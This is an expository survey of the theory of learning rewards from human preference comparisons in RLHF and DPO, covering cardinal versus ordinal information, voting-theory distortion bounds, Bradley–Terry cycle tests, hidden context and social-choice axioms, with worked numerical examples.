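A reward function ranks all models correctly only if the differences it assigns between responses are right up to a single scale factor shared by all prompts. The order of responses to each prompt isn't enough to determine those differences. Whitfill and Slocum prove, using only two prompts and two models, that any algorithm given only these orders can therefore choose the wrong model.

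Suppose the engineer has to choose between model A, which is better on the medication question, and model B, which is better on one thank-you note. One developer puts the gap between the better and worse responses at 10 for the medication question and 1 for the note, and so prefers A by 9. Another developer, who runs a greeting-card service, puts the gaps at 1 and 10, and so prefers B by 9. Both agree that the correct medication answer beats the dangerous one and that the polished note beats the plain one, so error-free comparisons produce the same dataset for both. An algorithm given that dataset and the two models therefore makes the same choice for both developers, which is wrong for one of them. More comparisons don't help, because each of them would also come out the same for both. Tossing a coin would still give each developer the wrong model half the time.

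The theorem applies to RLHF, to DPO, and to methods that adjust for the strength of a preference but take that strength from a reward model fitted to ordinal comparisons. It concerns a single developer's preferences, so it would hold even if all labelers agreed. It does not establish how often an algorithm will choose wrongly or how much worse the chosen model will be. An engineer who knows that medication errors matter more than plain notes can give medical prompts extra weight by hand, but this is also a cardinal judgement, and it comes from the engineer rather than the comparisons.

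### Prompts as voters

Zhao and colleagues use voting theory to measure how much value such mistakes can lose. They treat each query as a voter and each strategy as a candidate, and each ballot ranks the strategies from best to worst at answering that query. The best strategy is the one with the highest total value over all queries, but an algorithm that learns from comparisons gets only the ballots.

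They illustrate the problem with three queries, three strategies and a model that can't tell the queries apart, so that it has to use one strategy for all of them. Suppose the strategies are brief, medium and detailed answers, with these values:

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total value | Wins against other strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Medium | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |
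| Detailed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Medium answers are the best choice overall, though they are never the best for any single query, but RLHF chooses brief answers. The last column is the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival it beats on each ballot. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* why the Bradley–Terry fit gives the same order. When every strategy has its own free score and all pairs are compared equally often, the best fit makes each strategy's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, so more wins mean a higher reward. Here the fitted rewards are 0.47 for brief, 0 for medium and −0.47 for detailed.

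The problem remains even if the reward model can distinguish between queries. The data for each query only rank three answers, so a fit that treats all queries alike will space the answers equally, say at 1, 0 and −1. The totals are then 1 for brief, 0 for medium and −1 for detailed.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the loss can be large for any starting model and any algorithm that learns only from comparisons. If the model has m strategies, then for some true values the best model that training could have produced is better than the one it produced by a factor of order √m. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons collected during training, as long as the queries far outnumber both the strategies and the distinctions the model can make between queries.

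A simplified version of the proof shows where √m comes from. Suppose the model has 100 strategies and can't distinguish any queries, which fall into ten equal groups, each with a different best strategy. Whatever policy the algorithm chooses, it uses at least one of those ten strategies no more than 10% of the time. Let the queries in that strategy's group get a value of 1 from it and almost nothing from any other, while all other queries get about 0.01 from every strategy, with tiny differences in value that keep the ballots unchanged. The trained model's average value is at most 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019, but using that strategy for every query would give 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, which is 5.7 times as much. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the factor is 51.

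This is a worst case, with values picked to defeat a policy that the algorithm has already chosen, and nobody knows how to count the strategies in a language model. So √m doesn't predict what RLHF loses in practice. The theorem does show that better algorithms and more comparisons of the same kind can't guarantee a good result.

### Correct answers with and without backtracking

Zhao and colleagues think this problem affects reasoning more than most uses of RLHF. A model that backtracks, stopping to recheck or revise its work, writes longer and messier answers but sometimes catches an error. Suppose the direct answer is better by 0.05 on nine problems out of ten, because it is tidier, and backtracking is better by 1 on the tenth, because it catches an error. The direct answer is preferred in nine of the ten comparisons, but backtracking is better by 0.55 in total.

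To see how a labeler would treat backtracking, they took 50 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and 50 from LiveBench, a mixed benchmark. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote ten answers to each problem. They paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct one that did not, and had Gemini 2.0 Pro pick the better one. Its instructions were either modelled on those for InstructGPT's labelers or a short request to choose. The table gives the share of choices that went to the answer without backtracking.

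| Answers in the pair | LiveBench, full instructions | LiveBench, short instructions | MATH, full instructions | MATH, short instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest without backtracking, longest with | 52% | 70% | 78% | 94% |
| Shortest without backtracking, shortest with | 56% | 70% | 72% | 78% |

The second row reduces the effect of length, though even the shortest backtracking answer may have been longer than the direct answer. The simulated labeler preferred the direct answer in every condition. This matches half of the pattern in the example above, where backtracking loses most comparisons by a little but occasionally wins by a lot. The large wins couldn't appear here because both answers in each pair were correct. Zhao and colleagues did find that most of DeepSeek R1's backtracking on ten problems served no purpose, which makes the pattern plausible. But they did not train a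 model on these choices, and people might have chosen differently.

One proposed remedy is to tell labelers not to penalise backtracking, but this works only if the engineer already knows which behaviour is useful. Another is to have them declare a tie unless one answer is much better, which works only where a coarse measure of success is enough.

### Whether inconsistent choices can supply the sizes

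Real labelers make mistakes, and how often they do can show how large a gap is. Suppose labelers were as noisy on thank-you notes as on the medication question, so that 95% picked the correct medication answer but only 57% picked the polished note. The fitted gaps would be 2.94 and 0.29, and model A would correctly score higher, by 2.94 to 0.88. The two developers in Whitfill and Slocum's proof would no longer produce the same data, because the greeting-card developer's labelers would be nearly unanimous about the notes and divided about the medication.

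This reply is sound if choices follow the Bradley–Terry model in differences of true worth, with the same noise on every prompt and enough labels to estimate the shares. Zhao and colleagues accept that earlier work proved RLHF optimal under such assumptions, but they doubt that anyone can check them in practice. On reasoning problems, for example, they think labelers' errors are unlikely to reflect how much a strategy is worth.

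Zhao and colleagues also show that the form of the noise matters. In the Bradley–Terry model with linear scores, an answer's strength is the value the engineer wants to maximise, and an answer worth u beats one worth u′ with probability u / (u + u′). Multiplying all the values on one prompt by ten therefore leaves every choice probability the same. The better of two medication answers worth 10 and 0.53 wins 95% of the time, and so does the better of two notes worth 1 and 0.053, so even a perfect record of these shares doesn't show which prompt matters more. For this model, Zhao and colleagues prove a loss factor of order m, which is larger than √m even though the algorithm gets more information. The factor is larger because some prompts can now matter much more than others. Their √m result holds even when the values on each prompt add up to 1, which rules out such differences.

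Whitfill and Slocum offer some evidence that fitted gaps miss real differences in importance. They asked labelers how much they would pay for the better answer, then trained one model on those amounts and another with ordinary DPO. On held-out pairs, the first model predicted the amounts with 56% lower squared error. It had the advantage of being trained on amounts, but the difference should have been small if choices alone had supplied the same information. They also observe that the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution, which they count as evidence against Bradley–Terry. This argument is weaker, because Bradley–Terry assumes logistic noise in each choice but nothing about how the gaps of different pairs are distributed.

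### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to collect the sizes directly. Their labelers saw two answers to a prompt, ranked them, and stated the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. If w is the stated amount for moving from y to y′, the loss for the pair is

( r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w )²

Training fits the reward gap between two answers to the amount people would pay to get the one they prefer, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss only makes their choice more probable. Cardinal DPO (CDPO) uses the same loss, with the policy's implicit reward in place of the explicit reward r. If people value money equally in all situations and the data cover every pair of answers, maximising this reward gives the best available model.

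The resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, has over 25,000 judgements from five labelers. They said that stating an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. One labeler gave 6.34 for a proper answer to a question about data structures when the alternative was the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". A slightly more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family" got 0.13. When several people labeled the same small set, their judgements matched about 67% of the time.

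The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on three prompts, few enough for a labeler to say which model was better overall. CDPO ranked the labeler's preferred model higher in 90.3% of 401 cases, against 83.3% for DPO. The two methods gave different answers in only 48 cases, of which CDPO got 92% right and DPO 33%. A tie between models counted as right for both. The same labelers gave the amounts and the overall verdicts, so the test shows that people's stated amounts roughly add up to their own judgement of a model. The method relies on this, though adding up three prompts is much easier than judging a model on thousands.

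In a simulation, a reward model supplied exact reward gaps for CDPO and only the order for DPO. CDPO's average reward ended up 50% higher than DPO's, and after 2,000 training steps it had already passed the level DPO reached after 14,000. This shows how valuable the sizes of the gaps would be if people could state them without error.

The gains were smaller with the real amounts. Whitfill and Slocum trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with each method and checked how often its implicit reward was higher for the answer the labeler preferred. They also ran Arena-Hard, which measures how often a model's answers beat GPT-4's.

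| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, where the answers differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, where the answers differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better where the stakes were higher and 11 points worse on style, which is the trade-off the method should make if style matters little. This is modest evidence, because both models were close to guessing on the unweighted measure, both lost nearly every Arena-Hard comparison, and the table has no error bars. The results also depended heavily on β, which is 0.1 in the table. At 0.01, CDPO led 65% to 50% on the unweighted measure, and at 0.25 both methods scored 34%, worse than guessing.

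### Whether money is a fair scale

Whitfill and Slocum's labelers only stated what they would pay. People often name a higher price than they would actually pay, which economists call hypothetical bias. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) covered 28 studies and found a median ratio of stated to actual amounts of 1.35, with some ratios far higher. The later *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 87 studies, puts the overstatement at a factor of two.

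If labelers doubled every amount, the ranking of models would stay the same, but a bias that differs between prompts could change it. In the running example, labelers would have to overstate the notes at least 3.3 times as much as the medication answer before model B ranked higher. A smaller difference in bias could reverse closer decisions, and the wide spread in Murphy and colleagues' ratios suggests that the bias varies widely.

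Asking people directly for an amount may still be better than using an indirect method. IfM's *Quick but not dirty* summarises Jonas Schmidt and Tammo Bijmolt's meta-analysis of 47 papers, in which indirect methods overestimated what consumers would pay by 10 percentage points more than direct questions did.

Money also means more to some people than to others. A wealthy labeler might offer $20 for an improvement and a student only $2, even if they value it equally. Whitfill and Slocum correct for this by dividing each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation. This works if labelers get a similar mix of prompts, but otherwise it can erase the differences between prompts that the amounts were meant to capture. Suppose one labeler sees only medical questions and offers $5, $10 and $15 for three improvements, while another sees only thank-you notes and offers $0.50, $1 and $1.50. The standard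 deviations are 5 and 0.5, so dividing turns both sets into 1, 2 and 3.

A labeler's own willingness to pay also may not be the right measure. Somebody who doesn't take the medication may offer little for a safe answer, even though another person's health depends on it. Instructions could ask labelers to imagine being the user, or to value the improvement from the developer's point of view, but the two could produce different exchange rates. Whitfill and Slocum also tried asking for values relative to a reference improvement worth 1, which avoids money but still requires choosing a point of view.

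### Grades, agreement and response times

A cheaper option is to let labelers say "much better" or "slightly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) fits these grades using thresholds that divide the possible reward gaps into one band per grade. The model's predictions were within one grade of the labeler's about 85% of the time, but this is a lenient test when there are only a few grades. The grades carry some information. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time, and they were more consistent where they had originally said "much better". But the thresholds make gaps comparable across prompts only if labelers use the words the same way for every prompt, and a labeler may well call both a safe medication answer and a polished note "much better".

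Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use signs of strength only to put comparisons in order. They group comparisons in which the sign should mean the same thing, for example all those by one labeler, and rank them from the strongest preference to the weakest. For a group of two with reward gaps d₁ and d₂, where the first preference is stronger, the loss is

−log( exp(d₁) / ( exp(d₁) + exp(d₂) + 1 ) ) − log( exp(d₂) / ( exp(d₂) + 1 ) )

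The first term pushes d₁ above both d₂ and zero, and the second is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for the weaker preference. The two comparisons may come from different prompts, so a ranking can show that the medication gap is larger than the thank-you gap. One such ranking doesn't show how much larger, but under certain assumptions, enough rankings determine the utilities up to a linear transformation. A comparison with no information about preference strength forms its own group and gets the ordinary loss, so the method can use both kinds of data.

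In Kaufmann and colleagues' test on MultiPref, ranking comparisons by how many of the four labelers agreed raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over Bradley–Terry. Using labelers' stated preference strengths raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and using response times did not work. These results measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether the sizes of the gaps improved. Agreement also can't settle the running example, because 95% of labelers agree in both the medication comparison and the notes comparison.

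In theory, response times could settle it. The drift-diffusion model, which *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies to reward learning, supposes that a person's leaning moves at random but drifts towards the better answer at a speed equal to the reward gap. The person chooses when the leaning reaches ½ in either direction. If P is the share who pick the better answer and T is the average time, then

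d = ( P − ½ ) / T

This stays true even if the random movement is stronger on some prompts than on others. If P is 95% on both prompts, a gap of 10 gives an average time of 0.045 and a gap of 1 gives 0.45. The medication choice would be ten times as fast, so the times would show a difference between the prompts that the shares don't show.

The formula holds only if people require the same amount of evidence before every decision. A conscientious labeler would probably take longer over a medication question because more is at stake, and the formula would then underestimate the reward gap for that question. Reading and fact-checking also take time. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) gives a loss that keeps small errors in the response-time model from biasing the reward, but an assumption that fails differently on each kind of prompt is a larger error than that. Kaufmann and colleagues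 suspect that the extra questions MultiPref labelers answered about each pair obscured the response times.

### Adding a few questions about size

Engineers may not need to measure the strength of every preference. In *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019) studied elections in which voters rank m candidates and then answer a few questions about how much they value some of the candidates. With about log² m questions per voter, their method picks a winner whose total value is within a constant factor of the best possible, however large m is. It uses binary search to find the points in each voter's ranking where the value drops below certain fractions of the favourite's, and treats the candidates between two such points as roughly equal. The guarantee still holds, with a worse constant, if each answer is only within a constant factor of the truth.

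Zhao and colleagues see this as the most promising way around their theorem. The number of questions is small compared with the number of strategies, but their analogy treats each prompt as a voter, so every prompt needs its own set of questions. With m = 1,000 strategies, log² m (base 2) is about 100 questions per prompt. Fewer are enough in easier cases. *Beyond the worst case* (Caragiannis and Fehrs, 2023) shows that one question per voter is nearly optimal on average if voters either like or dislike each candidate and their values are random.

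Amanatidis and colleagues also allow questions such as "is this candidate worth at least twice as much to you as that one?", which are easier to answer. But their guarantee for these questions assumes that each voter's values add up to the same total. For prompts, that would make the medication question and a thank-you note equally important by assumption. At least some of the questions therefore need a unit that applies to all prompts, such as money or a reference improvement.

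In the running example, one question per prompt would be enough. If the stated values were 10 for the medication gap and 1 for the thank-you gap, those values and the 95% shares would show how noisy the choices are on each prompt. The remaining gaps, such as the one between the correct medication answer and the vague one, could then be worked out from comparisons.

The reward model needs a separate noise level for each kind of prompt, so that the stated values determine the gaps and the choices determine the noise. Without this, adding a squared-error loss for the stated values to the Bradley–Terry loss would work poorly, because the squared-error loss would pull the medication gap towards 10 and the Bradley–Terry loss would pull it towards 2.94. For prompts without a stated value, the model would have to predict the noise level from similar prompts.

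### Keeping the sizes during training

Collecting the right sizes achieves little if the training algorithm then discards them, as GRPO does when it divides each prompt's rewards by their spread. GRPO then weighs prompts in its own way. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out the weights for tasks where an answer is simply right or wrong. If the model succeeds on a prompt with probability p, GRPO gives a small improvement there a weight of

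1 / √( p · (1 − p) )

An improvement in the success rate therefore counts 2.3 times as much on a prompt with a 5% or 95% success rate as the same improvement on a prompt with a 50% success rate, whatever the prompts are about. Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, gives equal improvements the same weight on every prompt.

Dividing by the spread of a prompt's scores can also amplify noise when the rewards come from a Bradley–Terry-style model. If all the answers to a prompt are about equally good, most of the spread in their scores is error, and dividing by a small spread gives that error as much weight as a real difference. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division in this setting improved both the quality and the variety of the model's answers.

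## Checking whether a single reward fits the choices of many people

A preference dataset pools the choices of many people, but the Bradley–Terry model treats them as noisy choices by one person with one reward function. Sometimes no reward function fits the pooled choices, and sometimes one fits perfectly even though the people want quite different things.

### The cycle test

In the Bradley–Terry model, log-odds are reward gaps. For three answers A, B and C, the gaps from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A add up to zero, whatever the rewards are. The log-odds must therefore do the same:

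log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C) + log-odds(C over A) = 0

The same holds for longer cycles. Conversely, if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle in the comparison graph, some reward function fits. Each answer's reward is the sum of the log-odds along a path to it, as before. All paths to an answer give the same sum, because two that disagreed would form a cycle with a non-zero sum. Pukdee and colleagues state the same condition with ratios. A reward function fits if and only if each answer y can be given a positive number h(y) such that the odds of choosing y over y′ equal h(y) / h(y′). Here h(y) is the exponential of the reward of y.

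The standard failure is the Condorcet paradox. Suppose the labelers fall into three equal groups, which rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. The first and third groups prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. Each answer beats the next by two to one, so each log-odds is log 2, or 0.69, and the sum around the cycle is 2.08. Every labeler is consistent, but no reward function can put A above B, B above C and C above A.

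Choices can fail the test without forming a cycle. In the earlier chain where A beats B and B beats C 75% of the time, but A beats C only 80% of the time, the order is clearly A, B, C. Yet the log-odds sum to 1.10 + 1.10 − 1.39 = 0.81. With 100 independent labels per pair, the standard error of that sum is 0.41, so this would be borderline evidence against the model. The earlier sum of 2.08 has a standard error of 0.37, so it would be very strong evidence.

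Many datasets can't fail the test because they contain no cycles. With two answers per prompt, there is only one pair to compare, and some reward gap fits any share of people preferring one answer to the other. Comparing all six pairs of four answers gives three independent cycles to check, and comparing all pairs of nine answers gives 28. Each pair also needs several labels, since a single label makes the estimated log-odds infinite.

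Passing the test doesn't show that people share a reward function, or even that people were involved. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly when the winning and losing answers to a prompt come independently from two separate sources. The reward for an answer is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first source to its probability under the second. A developer could build such a dataset by having a strong model write all the winners and a weak model write all the losers. Pukdee and colleagues warn that Bradley–Terry may fit badly if each winner was made by editing the loser, because the two answers are not independent.

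### What fitting returns when no reward fits

The training procedure returns a reward function even when none fits. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, it returns the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true shares. If P is the true share on a pair and Q the predicted one, the distance is

P · log( P / Q ) + (1 − P) · log( (1 − P) / (1 − Q) )

averaged over pairs, with each pair weighted by how often labelers compared it. At the best fit, every answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. In the three-group example, with all pairs compared equally often, each answer wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, or half overall. All three rewards are therefore equal, and the model predicts 50% for every pair. Even the best ranking of the three answers would agree with only 56% of the choices, while a predictor that could look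 at each pair separately would get 67%.

The order can depend on the weights. Suppose the groups stay the same, but labelers compare one of the three pairs ten times as often as each of the others.

| Pair compared ten times as often | Fitted order, best first |
|---|---|
| A and B | A, C, B |
| B and C | B, A, C |
| C and A | C, B, A |

In the first row the rewards are 0.29, 0 and −0.29. The fit is nearly right for the common pair, predicting that 64% prefer A to B when the true figure is 67%, but it predicts the wrong preference in both rare pairs. Whoever decided how often each pair was compared therefore also determined which option got the highest reward, probably without knowing it.

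Pukdee and colleagues checked the closest-fit result in a simulation. They started from choices that followed a known reward, then added cycles by shifting the shares around triples of answers, giving each answer as many extra wins as extra losses. This doesn't change the fitted reward, which depends only on each answer's total wins. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the reward fell from 0.25 to 0.07 with the cycles and from 0.24 to 0.10 without them. The average error in the predicted shares fell to 2.8 percentage points without the cycles but was still 6.6 points with them. More data would not have removed most of that remaining error, because no reward function can represent the cycles.

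### How often human choices form cycles

No one seems to have published a measurement of how often people's choices between AI outputs are cyclic. The usual datasets can't supply one, because most have a single pair per prompt, and the InstructGPT labelers gave rankings, which rule out cycles within one person's judgements.

The evidence is theoretical. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, cite a proof that with only three labelers, the probability of a majority cycle somewhere among the answers approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. But thousands of possible answers can contain a cycle somewhere even if cycles are rare, so *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) goes too far when it concludes from results of this kind that reward-based alignment is statistically fragile. If three people rank three answers at random, the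 majority preference is cyclic only one time in 18, and with a very large number of people this rises only to about 9%. People who agree to some extent about what makes a good answer should produce fewer cycles.

There are reasons to expect some cycles. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) explains that they occur when different attributes dominate different comparisons. This can happen even with a single labeler. If three answers rank A-B-C on accuracy, B-C-A on tone and C-A-B on length, a person who picks whichever answer is better on two of the three criteria will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

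To measure the rate, a researcher would have to separate such patterns from ordinary mistakes. Suppose people follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the three answers have rewards of 2.20, 1.10 and 0. If each pair is labelled once, the three labels will still form a cycle 11% of the time, or 25% of the time if the answers are equally good. Counting cycles in single labels would therefore greatly overstate the problem. The log-odds test avoids this by using the share of judgements that favour each answer, so it needs many judgements of each pair.

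### When people disagree about what is better

With only two answers there can be no cycle, so a reward always fits. Suppose A is better by 1 for each of 60 people, and B is better by 10 for each of another 40. If everyone picks the answer that is better for them, A gets 60% of the choices and the fitted reward is higher for A by log(60/40), or 0.41. But averaged over all 100 people, B is better by (40 × 10 − 60 × 1) / 100 = 3.4.

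Noise can help here, as it did with a single labeler. If each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model, the 60 people with a weak preference often pick B by mistake, while the other 40 almost never pick A. A's share drops to 44%, and the fitted reward now favours B, but by only 0.25. Suppose each person's log-odds are k times their own reward gap, where k measures how sharply people respond to a difference. The fitted reward orders A and B correctly only when k is below 1.61, so more careful labelers would make it worse.

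Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a more realistic case. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers come from well-off families and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which saves the majority a little reading but may leave some poorer students unable to afford college. The reward model can't correct for this because its inputs don't include the customer's income. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information hidden context. It also includes the labeler's identity, mood and instructions.

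### A count of wins instead of an average

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that under hidden context, the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of choices an answer wins against the others. This is the same voting rule as earlier, with people instead of prompts as the voters. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs and a reward model that can give every answer any score.

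They also show how this differs from averaging what people want. When everyone picks the answer they prefer, an answer's Borda count is the share of all answers that a person likes less, counting ties as half, averaged over people. Someone for whom the best answer is worth ten times the second-best counts the same as someone with the same ranking who barely cares. The reward can therefore underweight the students who need the grant. Ignoring how strongly people feel also limits the influence of a few people with extreme wishes, which Siththaranjan and colleagues point out is sometimes desirable.

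In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two of five people rank red above green and green above blue, and the other three rank blue above red and red above green.

| | Wins against red | Wins against blue | Wins against green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Red has the most wins, although three of the five people like blue best. The fitted rewards are 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green, so the model predicts that 58% will choose red over blue, but 60% choose blue.

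Green comes nowhere near winning, but without it blue would have beaten red by three to two. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this sensitivity as a known weakness of the Borda count, since adding options similar to existing ones can change the winner. In RLHF a language model usually writes the answers that people compare, so the kinds of answers it tends to produce affect which good answer ranks first. The same paper suggests that some models may feel like "the safe average" partly because the Borda count favours widely acceptable second choices. That is plausible, but the effect is hard to separate from that of deliberate safety training.

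Siththaranjan and colleagues add that labelers can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the three who like blue best pretend to rank red last, red's total drops to 4, green's rises to 5, and blue wins with 6.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted order matches the order of average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for each answer, provided the distribution meets a mild condition on its shape. Ordinary noise often meets these conditions, but opinions about the Pell Grant do not, because they vary far more than opinions about most other content. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can recover the order of average utility in every case from error-free comparisons with hidden context, however many comparisons it uses.

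### How much the average person can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang work out how large the loss can be. Each person gives every answer a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers by a personal Bradley–Terry model with the same sharpness k. Distortion is the average utility of the best available policy divided by that of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

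(k / 2) · (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

when there are many answers, even with unlimited people. RLHF without a KL limit has a distortion of at most the square of this.

| Sharpness k | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

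The proof of the lower limit uses a population that looks indifferent. Let k be 5, and suppose 20% of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 80% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. Against any other answer, A gets 99.3% of the choices in the first group and 38% in the second, or 50% overall. The remaining answers also tie with each other, so all the log-odds are zero, the data pass the cycle test, and a constant reward fits perfectly. No method can find A from these data except by luck, even though A has an average utility of 0.20 and every other answer has 0.08.

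The loss arises because the logistic curve flattens out. A preference ten times as strong doesn't move a person's choice probability ten times as far from 50%. If it did, the share of choices would directly measure the average difference in utility.

A KL limit can make RLHF much worse. Again with k = 5, suppose 97% of people value A at 0.2, B at 0 and C at 1, while the other 3% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Against C, A wins 3.2% of choices and B wins 3.6%. If almost every comparison is between C and either A or B, the fitted reward is higher for B than for A, although 71% of people would choose A over B in a direct comparison. This does no harm while C is available. But if the starting model almost never writes C, and the KL limit keeps it that way, training moves the policy from A, which has an average utility of 0.19, towards B, which has an average utility of 0.03. At k = 10, average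 utility in a similar population falls by a factor of about 500.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang prove that the worst-case loss grows exponentially with k. Their proof works only if the compared answers differ greatly from what the starting model writes. They leave open how large the loss can get when the two match, which is closer to common practice. The proof also covers only a single prompt and uses populations chosen to make the loss large, so it doesn't predict the loss for an actual group of labelers.

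### What pairs hide and rankings show

One response would be to find the groups in the data and treat them separately, but pairwise shares may not be enough to identify them. A population that is half A-B-C and half C-B-A splits evenly on every pair. So does a population in which all six rankings are equally common, where each person's ranking is in effect random.

| | Half A-B-C, half C-B-A | All six rankings equally common |
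|---|---|---|
| Choose A over B | 50% | 50% |
| Choose B over C | 50% | 50% |
| Choose A over C | 50% | 50% |
| Rank B first | 0% | 33% |

Separate pairwise choices cannot distinguish the two populations, however many are collected. Asking people to pick the best of all three would distinguish them after only a few responses, because nobody in the first population picks B. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem that when labelers differ, pairwise preferences alone cannot identify the distribution of preferences among them, and rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

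Pairwise choices alone can't determine what share of a population holds each possible ranking of three answers. There are six rankings, and their shares must add up to 100%, which leaves five unknown numbers, but the three pairs give only three. Asking people to rank all three answers gives all five. With more answers, rankings of three aren't always enough. Four answers have 24 rankings and so 23 unknowns, and the four possible triples give at most 20 numbers. A developer who assumes that the population consists of a few groups, each with its own Bradley–Terry model, has fewer unknowns to estimate and may need less information.

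Recording who made each choice can also help. In the first population, everyone who chooses A over B also chooses B over C, while in the second only a third do. *Distortion of AI Alignment* notes that a sufficiently elaborate method might use such correlations when each person makes at least two comparisons. The InstructGPT labelers' rankings contained this information, but splitting them into pairs and fitting one reward discarded it.

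Finding the groups doesn't show how strongly their members prefer one option to another. In the half-and-half population, suppose everyone's favourite is worth 10 to them and their least favourite 0, so that A and C each average 5. B might be worth 9 to everyone, which would make it a good compromise, or only 1, which would make it the worst choice of the three. The rankings are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires one of the cardinal measures described earlier, such as stated amounts or a reference improvement.

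### Tests from voting theory

Since nobody can work out average utility from the comparisons, some researchers set a weaker standard. Voting theorists judge a rule by whether it meets basic requirements called axioms. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the rule ranks the preferred answer higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule returns that ranking.

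The colour example violates the second axiom. Majorities prefer blue to red, red to green and blue to green, so the rule should return blue, red, green, but the fitted reward puts red first. The first axiom, Pareto optimality, holds if the reward model can give each answer any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that both axioms can fail when the reward is a weighted sum of features, as it is in the last layer of a typical reward model. The result holds for the Bradley–Terry loss and nearly every other convex loss.

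A smaller version of their construction shows how everyone's agreement can get lost. Describe each answer by two features:

| Answer | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | −0.01 | 0.005 |

In one example, 60 per cent of people give the two features weights of 1 and 3, which ranks the answers A, B, C′, C. The rest give them weights of −1 and 0, which ranks the answers C′, C, B, A. Everyone prefers C′ to C, but fitting one pair of weights to all the choices gives about 0.19 and 0.13, which puts C′ slightly below C. These two answers are so similar that reversing their order barely increases the loss and does little harm, while weights that ordered them correctly would fit the other pairs worse. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and as a way of comparing methods, and don't claim to outperform RLHF.

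Xiao and colleagues defend current practice, arguing that each pair in real datasets usually has one label, so the recorded share preferring either answer is 0% or 100%. They prove that fitting a reward to such data satisfies pairwise majority consistency and ranks first any answer that beats all the others. The fit can still violate Pareto optimality. If the recorded labels are A over B, B over C and C over A, it gives all three answers equal rewards, even though every label comparing A and B favours A.

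The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the "majority" on each pair is now one person. Suppose each pair of colours is judged by a different member of the five, chosen at random. Blue wins both its comparisons 30% of the time, red wins both of its own 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the other 30%. The fit reproduces whichever result was drawn, so red comes first more often than blue. A neural network also treats similar pairs as repetitions of each other, so the share of labels favouring one option can again fall between 0% and 100%, and the fit again follows the Borda count.

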